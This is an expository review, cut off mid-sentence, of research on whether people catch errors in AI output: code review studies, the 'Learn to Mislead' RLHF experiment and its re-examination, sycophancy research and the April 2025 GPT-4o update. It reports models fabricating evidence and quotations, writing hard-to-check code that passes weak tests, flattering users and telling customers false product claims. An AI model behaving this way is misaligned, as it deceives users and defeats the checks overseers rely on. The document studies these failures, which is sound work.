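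Whether participants corrected a defect depended as much on the defect as on the programmer. They corrected 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. Average detection rates, including those in Kabir's and Kaufman's experiments, therefore depend heavily on which bugs the researchers chose to plant.

After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Feedback had less effect on their confidence, which fell from 4.17 to 4.09. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants corrected half of the silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct answer came in between. The one-in-11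 figure comes from six people, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

### Watching reviewers read

Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they corrected the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the difference is the time needed to repair the code. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements with smart glasses and found no pattern that reliably predicted whether someone would catch a defect. Long pauses in typing were a better predictor, perhaps because people stop typing when they read and think.

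*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful with code labelled as AI-written. In the study, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before AI assistants were common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

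Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage and almost nothing for very short ones. Many participants said they had also read the labelled code more closely, but their eyes moved in jumps of the same length with or without the label. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so the extra time didn't come with closer reading. Khojah and colleagues told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They planted faults in the files but did not record who found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped reviewers catch bugs.

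### Reviewing AI-written code at work

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging. AI tools have increased the number of these requests. Developers surveyed and interviewed for *Level Up!* (2026) linked this increase to tired reviewers and to shallow or skipped reviews, partly because people who submit AI-written code don't always take responsibility for it. One described a change that fixed the intended problem but had another fault, which the team noticed only after merging the change.

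Reviewers do not seem to be harder on AI-written changes. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that AI agents often wrote new code when they could have reused existing code, which makes software harder to maintain. Yet reviewers' comments were more neutral or positive on the agents' pull requests than on those written by people. Redundant code can run correctly, so a reviewer has to know the rest of the project to notice the redundancy.

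If reviewers miss more bugs in AI-written code, that code should need repair more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checks this against one company's records. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, programmers submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The records don't show whether a fix repaired the earlier change, and they leave out bugs that someone else fixed or that nobody had found. The researchers call the result suggestive.

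Other field studies start from known bugs. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of known bugs with software that guesses whether an AI wrote a passage. It attributed 10.8% of the bugs in one collection and 5.6% in the other to AI. These shares depend on the guesses being right, and they don't show how many AI-written bugs reviewers had caught.

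These studies don't measure how often reviewers accept a naturally occurring bug from a current model. The controlled experiments use bugs that researchers planted or took from older models, and the field studies cover only bugs that somebody eventually found. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written requests, lists as future work both tracing what happens to AI-written code after merging and testing how it affects reviewers' judgement and fatigue.

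Programmers also use agents without a colleague reviewing the result. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that in 41% of cases the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. The agents rarely expressed uncertainty, and in tools such as Claude Code they asked the user for clarification in only about 3% of their turns. Users typically discovered errors only when they inspected the output themselves.

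## Training a model on approval: the "Learn to Mislead" experiment and its re-examination

Raters accept many wrong answers even when nobody has tried to make them convincing. RLHF could make this worse by training a model to write more of whatever raters approve of. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this, which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Earlier researchers had built misleading models on purpose, either by telling a model to deceive people or by training one to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained with what they called a standard RLHF pipeline would learn to mislead without anyone intending it to. The later dispute was mainly about whether their pipeline was standard.

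### Two tasks with known answers

The researchers needed tasks with known correct answers. For reading, they used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers reduced the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

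The programming task used APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The researchers started with two small models. For the reading task, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For the programming task, they fine-tuned a DeepSeek model of the same size on correct solutions. They then trained both with reinforcement learning, using rewards that stood in for human approval.

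### Three stand-ins for human approval

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments on reading questions, taken from an earlier study of AI debate. The other learned general preferences from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.

No collection of human judgements of programs was large enough to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters checked programs mostly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that the starting model's programs passed most often.

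This automatic reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so a program's performance on two easy tests predicted approval better than whether the program worked.

### The people who judged the answers

People judged the models' answers only after the models had been trained. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers kept 35 people after dropping those who did badly, especially those who always agreed with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, and kept ten after dropping those who cheated with ChatGPT or wrote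 invalid tests. Because these raters were carefully chosen, they are probably harder to fool than the average paid rater.

Raters on the reading task had three minutes per question and could see the passage. At 240 words a minute, they could read about 720 words, a fifth of the passage, so they had to search for the relevant part. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the code. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

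Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so an unsure rater counted as not accepting the answer.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, correctness stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two choices.

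| Setting | Change in approval | Rater error, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

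In the first setting, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, leaving out those it got wrong only before or only after. Questions in the reading task had only two choices, so a model that was wrong both times must have picked the same wrong answer, and the increase of about 24 points comes entirely from the way it argued. For each task, the researchers chose 200 questions on which the two versions of the model were both right or both wrong, in equal shares, and added 50 on which they differed. Each false-acceptance rate is therefore based on only about 100 questions. By a rough calculation, chance could move each gap by about 13 points, which isn't enough to explain increases of 18 to 24.

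Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the overall increase was not due to a few gullible raters. Raters also tried no less hard when judging the trained model. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

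Raters also became more confident in wrong answers, but this result is weaker because the payments encouraged them to overstate their confidence. A programming rater who reported 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2. Someone who thought a program had a 60% chance of working would expect to earn $5.80 by claiming certainty and $3.20 by choosing 75%. Wen and colleagues warn that the confidence labels aren't true probabilities.

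The experiment doesn't test whether expertise protects raters. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since all their reading raters were experienced readers and all their programming raters knew Python. Programming raters accepted fewer wrong answers than reading raters, but they also had more time, could run the code, and were doing a different task. In the reading task, the passage contained everything needed to judge the answer, so raters mainly lacked time.

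### How the wrong answers became convincing

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more believable after training. Asked about redirecting funds to free, open-access journals, both versions wrongly answered that this would increase publishers' funds. The starting model offered general reasoning, while the trained one gave what looked like quotations from the passage, including a 2006 study and estimated gains of billions of dollars a year for national economies. The rater agreed with the trained model because of the "statement and statistics". Even if the figures had been real, they measured gains to whole economies, not publishers' income.

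The trained model also quoted real lines from a passage that made a wrong answer seem supported, which could mislead even raters who checked the quotations. It argued more consistently than the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one choice and ended up defending the other, a mistake raters noticed easily.

In programming, raters looked for common mistakes and ran their own tests, and training made both habits less useful. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give every customer change. The starting model's program decided whether the clerk could change a large note by looking at the notes of the two previous customers, without checking that there had been two. The rater saw this mistake at once. The trained model's program included the check and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

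The other habit was to run a few simple tests, which is close to what the training reward had measured. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the rater's first test, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test a rater wrote. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but the rater rejected it because its clear structure exposed a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its code was so tangled that the rater turned to testing, and it passed all three tests the rater wrote.

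The trained model's wrong programs were generally harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and more branching. Researchers can also train models to write solutions that people find easy to check.

### A model trained on correctness instead

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

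Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than under the imitation rewards. In programming, raters' confidence also matched the facts better. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't make wrong answers persuasive.

On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and many raters chose "unsure". An unsure verdict counts as not accepting the answer, so false acceptance stayed low partly because raters found the explanations too poor to trust, whether or not the answer was right.

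Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers automatically, with a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar classifier had scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. The sabotaging model had learned when to write bad code, which may leave a clear internal trace that is missing when a model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

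### What a second team found in the code

Other researchers soon cited the experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how training rewards can change a model's behaviour abruptly, calls the experiment a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its argument.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, came to doubt this while trying to build on the experiment. They posted their findings in December 2025, and ICLR accepted them for its 2026 blog track. They first reproduced the main training result for the reading model with the Chatbot Arena reward, with reward rising during training while correctness fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' published starting model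 already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. To estimate the effect, they gave GPT-4o each question with the full and shortened stories, and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer it. According to GPT-4o, it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, since it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

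A second problem was that the reward model received only the question, the two choices and the model's argument, not the story. It therefore couldn't check quotations or confirm answers, though it could still reward arguments that sounded right. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the story's omission or mention that the code shortened the stories.

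Chandna and colleagues argue that any developer would treat both problems as serious bugs. In their view, the training setup unintentionally pushed the model towards deception, much like the setups used to build misleading models on purpose. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

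The re-examination may overstate its claim that the model could not learn to be right, because training on true correctness did raise correctness in the original control. If that control used the same shortened stories, the model could learn something from the questions that remained answerable, or from the wording of the choices. The imitation rewards gave it little reason to do so.

### Training again with the whole story

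Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

- Both the model and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2, which can't take in such long texts.
- The model had to reason before giving its answer, and the reward model received instructions to judge the evidence and distrust quotations that did not match the story.

Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so higher reward now corresponded to better answers.

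To separate the effects, they ran the training again with the newer model and the new prompts, but with the shortened stories and without showing the reward model any story. Correctness stayed close to guessing, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement.

It is less clear what removed the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues count reward hacking only when the reward rises and correctness falls, and by that definition it had already disappeared in this run. Their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to missing information, but this run left out the same information. By their own definition, then, the newer model or the new prompts must have made the difference, and they did not test these separately.

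The definition also matters, because Wen and colleagues require only that correctness fail to rise with the reward. The chart notes suggest that the reward rose in every run. If so, the run with shortened stories still fits the original definition, even though the model learned little beyond guessing.

The re-examination has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It retrained the model in only one of the three settings, because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days and only one could be done at a time. It argues that the other reading setting has the same flaws, which seems right, since that setting's reward model didn't see the story even while learning from human judgements.

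They also didn't have people judge the new model's answers. They point out that a model that doesn't fool the reward model is unlikely to learn to fool people, and the original paper makes a similar argument. But the new model got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those were.

### The programming result

The problems with the reading task don't apply directly to programming, where the reward came from running the code. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code also cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suspect the token limit encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read. A model that saw only part of the problem might also have added complicated code to cover cases it had to guess at.

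They did not retrain the programming model, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The increase in false acceptance from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the strongest remaining part of the original evidence.

The experiment is evidence about a particular kind of training, though. The researchers designed the reward to copy raters' habit of running a couple of easy tests, and used no human preferences. The result shows that a model trained to pass a weak check can also mislead people who use a similar check. A developer who rewards programs for passing only a few tests runs the same risk, even without collecting human ratings.

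### The original researchers' reply

Chandna and colleagues included a reply from the original team in the first version of their post, but the ICLR blog track version leaves it out.

The original researchers call their experiment a "model organism", meaning a simplified system for studying a problem, like the fruit fly in biology. They say they deliberately built flaws into the rewards but did not intend the model to deceive people. They never prompted it to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly.

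They also defend the setup as realistic, because human raters can't check a long article in a few minutes and a reward model that never sees the article is in a similar position. They add that popular training software commonly shortens the input, and that although leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid this, many other companies don't.

The point about raters is partly fair, since nobody reads 3,750 words in three minutes. But the raters, unlike the reward model, could search the passage for a quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the AI debate study that supplied the human judgements had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

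Shortening inputs may be common, but that defense doesn't address the problem that a model shown a tenth of a story usually can't answer questions about the rest, however good its raters are. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice and contrasted it with earlier work that used rewards "designed to be hacked", so readers had little reason to think of the experiment as a model organism.

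The two teams disagree partly about what "unintended" means. The original researchers regard intention as a matter of degree and stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. Chandna and colleagues think that the underlying risk is plausible, especially for future models, but that the original setup probably inflated the effect considerably.

### When persuading pays better than being right

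An example with invented numbers explains both results. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers, 30% of plainly written wrong answers and 70% of persuasive wrong answers. A model that knows the right answer gets more approval by giving it (80%) than by giving a persuasive wrong answer (70%).

A model that doesn't know the answer to a two-choice question will guess correctly about half the time. If it writes plainly and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its overall approval is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. If persuasive writing raises approval of its wrong answers to 70%, its overall approval is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75%, which is 20 points higher even though the model is right no more often.

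| What the model does | Right answers | Approval | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and writes plainly | 50% | 55% | 27% |
| Guesses and writes persuasively | 50% | 75% | 47% |
| Finds 72% of the answers and writes plainly | 72% | 66% | 13% |
| Finds 72% of the answers and writes persuasively | 72% | 77% | 25% |
| Always finds the answer | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The original reading model was close to the top row and could improve mainly by moving to the second row. Once the model has the full story, it can also improve by learning to answer correctly, which fits the rise in correctness that Chandna and colleagues found.

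The reward model did not have access to the story, which made matters worse. If a reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it might accept 30% of plain answers and 70% of persuasive ones, whether or not they are correct. The model being trained then earns no reward for learning the right answer, only for being persuasive.

The table also shows why the re-examination doesn't settle what happens to false acceptance. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly still gains 11 points of approval by making the 28% it gets wrong persuasive. A quarter of the accepted answers from that model would be wrong, about the same share as for the plain guesser, so the gain in accuracy would hardly help someone who relies on accepted answers. Chandna and colleagues' results don't show whether their model learned to do this. Finding out would require showing its answers to raters and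 comparing false acceptance before and after training.

### When the model knows the truth but the truth disappoints

The example assumes that raters prefer right answers. Two Princeton studies examined a case where they may not. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Sometimes no product has the feature the customer wants, so an honest answer is disappointing.

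The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and supplied all these ratings.

They then recruited 200 people through Prolific to shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the product. The researchers also calculated a score for how well each purchase turned out:

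- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product was suitable

Someone who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $1,000 would score 0.67.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
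| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the purchase turned out | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer looking only at those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served customers better. People noticed the difference once they had the facts, which suggests that they had missed it more for lack of information than for lack of skill.

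A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often a Llama 3 chatbot told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted:

| What the chatbot could see | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

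The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave each option. After training, these estimates stayed much more accurate than its claims to customers. Training had mostly weakened the link between what the model could report correctly and what it told people.

The chatbot was given the product information, so missing input can't explain this result, which makes it useful evidence in the dispute over the reading task. But an AI judge provided the training ratings, and another model classified the claims. The human study didn't include an untrained chatbot, so it shows that ratings made after the outcome are better to train on than immediate ratings, but not how much the immediate ratings had worsened the model.

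### Other tests of training on approval

Several later experiments rewarded models for changing people's minds or winning an audience, which is similar to rewarding approval, but gave no reward for being right. In all of them, accuracy or honesty suffered.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models more persuasive by 2.32 percentage points on average. For the most advanced commercial models, the gain was only about 0.63 points, possibly because their replies varied less.

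The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More persuasive replies contained more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The conversations lasted about nine minutes, so participants had little chance to verify the claims.

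In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models competed for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to remain truthful.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied how the change comes about, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another model acted as a juror and gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability rose.

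With a sceptical juror, training increased the average rise in the probability of conviction from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model. The number of invented pieces of evidence grew from about one per trial to more than six. Inventing evidence and logical argument were both among the tactics most closely linked to success, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, even when asked outside the trial, so some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate deception.

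Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, some honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

Much of this newer evidence relies on AI judges to decide what counts as misleading, and small choices in how the judging is done can change the results. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a paper that Fluri also worked on, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same model answers with different AI judges and cut-off points. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rise from one invented claim to six is too large to explain this way, but smaller differences could be due to the choice of judge or cut-off.

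*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a bias in raters' preference data makes a model more likely to agree with its users after training.

None of these experiments repeats the original test with its problems fixed. That would require giving a model all the information it needs, training it on real human ratings, and having people judge whether its answers are correct before and after training.

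### How far leading laboratories still train on human ratings

The risk for current models also depends on how much of their training still uses human approval, now that AI judges and automatic checks do much of the rating. Lambert writes that companies now pursue many more goals in training after the first stage than the ones that originally motivated RLHF. He says RLHF is now used mostly to match people's preferences for style and performance, and he expects concerns about harmful behaviour to become more important again.

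He gives no figure for the share of training that relies on human ratings. AI judges may repeat raters' mistakes too, because a judge trained on human preferences may have learned them.

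## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings against expert testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with more influence from users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and affirmed whatever they already believed or wanted. Unlike the models in the experiments on approval, which were not released to the public, it was deployed in a product with 500 million weekly users.

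OpenAI first explained the problem publicly in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributing it to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and raising one weight reduces the relative influence of the other signals.

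The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that this change and others, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

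A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.64 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that teams inside the company reached a similar conclusion, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Both accounts ultimately rely on OpenAI's own analysis.

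### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

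Experienced staff also tested the model in conversations OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec well and relied partly on their own judgement of whether the model behaved as it should. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the newspaper's account is right, the testers had specifically identified sycophancy.

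OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had no sycophancy score to weigh against the favourable user data, only a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Withdrawal and later changes

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

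The earlier version had the problem too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its late-March update, one of the recent updates that chief executive Sam Altman publicly called "sycophant-y". The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models and give feedback before launch.

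OpenAI also changed its training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. If OpenAI measured the improvement with the same kind of scorer it used in training, these figures may overstate it, because the model could have learned to avoid whatever that scorer detects.

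OpenAI kept using signs of user satisfaction after it withdrew the update. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The withdrawn version did well on daily returns. People can return because of flattery as well as usefulness, so return rates need to be paired with a separate check of the answers.

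### What users and testers were able to judge

Unlike paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions, ChatGPT's users rated answers to their own, which were often about their plans or feelings. They knew best what they wanted, but they were unlikely to be neutral about whether their business idea was good. Their ratings also differed from votes on Chatbot Arena, where a model tuned to please voters had caused a dispute earlier that month. Arena voters compare two answers, while a ChatGPT user giving a thumbs-up usually sees only one.

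The testers knew how the model was supposed to behave and how earlier versions had behaved, but they were not experts on cafes or users' personal problems. A user who is told that an idea is brilliant may take this as a judgement of the idea, whereas someone who has tried many prompts can notice that the model praises nearly everything. The testers also had more time and were looking for faults, so the case can't show how much their experience alone mattered.

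It also doesn't show that most users changed their minds after the launch. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority, while others still enjoyed the praise. Some may have liked the compliments at first and tired of them later, which would fit OpenAI's remark that it had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company published no ratings that would distinguish between these possibilities.

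The case is also weak evidence about factual errors. The faults OpenAI described were flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and an answer can do all of this without stating anything false. OpenAI published no gold labels or false-acceptance rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the users who approved of the overly agreeable model also accepted more wrong answers from it.

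### When training increases agreement

Sycophancy becomes a matter of correctness when the user believes something false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* considers prompts that contain a false belief and divides the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, ideal RLHF training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β is the strength of the training.

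If p is the share of answers that endorse the belief before training, the change in that share is

p(1 − p)(M_endorse − M_correct) / Z.

M_endorse is the average of e^(βr) over the endorsing answers, M_correct is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Everything outside the second bracket is positive, unless the model already gives only one kind of answer. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic exactly when M_endorse is larger than M_correct. When training is weak, comparing the average scores of the two groups is enough.

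Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and that every endorsing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one. Under the standard formula for reward models, raters would prefer the endorsing answer 62% of the time. Training on this mild preference would raise the share of endorsing answers from 30% to 41% with β at 1, and to 76% with β at 4.

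To trace the scores back to raters, the researchers use pairs of answers in which one endorses the belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share who prefer it. If these log-odds average above zero and raters' choices fit the standard formula, endorsing answers get a higher average score than correcting ones.

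Even if raters prefer answers that endorse a user's false belief in most comparisons, training won't necessarily make the model more sycophantic. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons but have a slightly lower average score, because the crude ones score far below the corrections and the others score only a little above them. Very light training would make the model a little less sycophantic, but stronger training would make it more sycophantic, since it favours the highest-scoring answers, and those endorse the belief.

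To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They generally favoured correction on the rest, so RLHF doesn't push towards agreement in every case.

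The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the direction the theory predicts, although the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

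The paper also suggests why thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users might be a particularly risky signal. When a prompt contains a mistaken belief, the person who wrote it is likely to share that belief and will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. An independent rater may not share the mistake. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

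The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop endorsement from increasing. In the example with the 30% share, the penalty is half a point. OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 uses a similar idea. Agreement is difficult to recognise reliably, because an answer can support a belief by what it leaves out.

### Models that learn which users to please

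A user's rating also differs from a paid rater's because the model may know something about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with this information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on feedback from simulated users. The original version of the model played most of these users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

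They wrote 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

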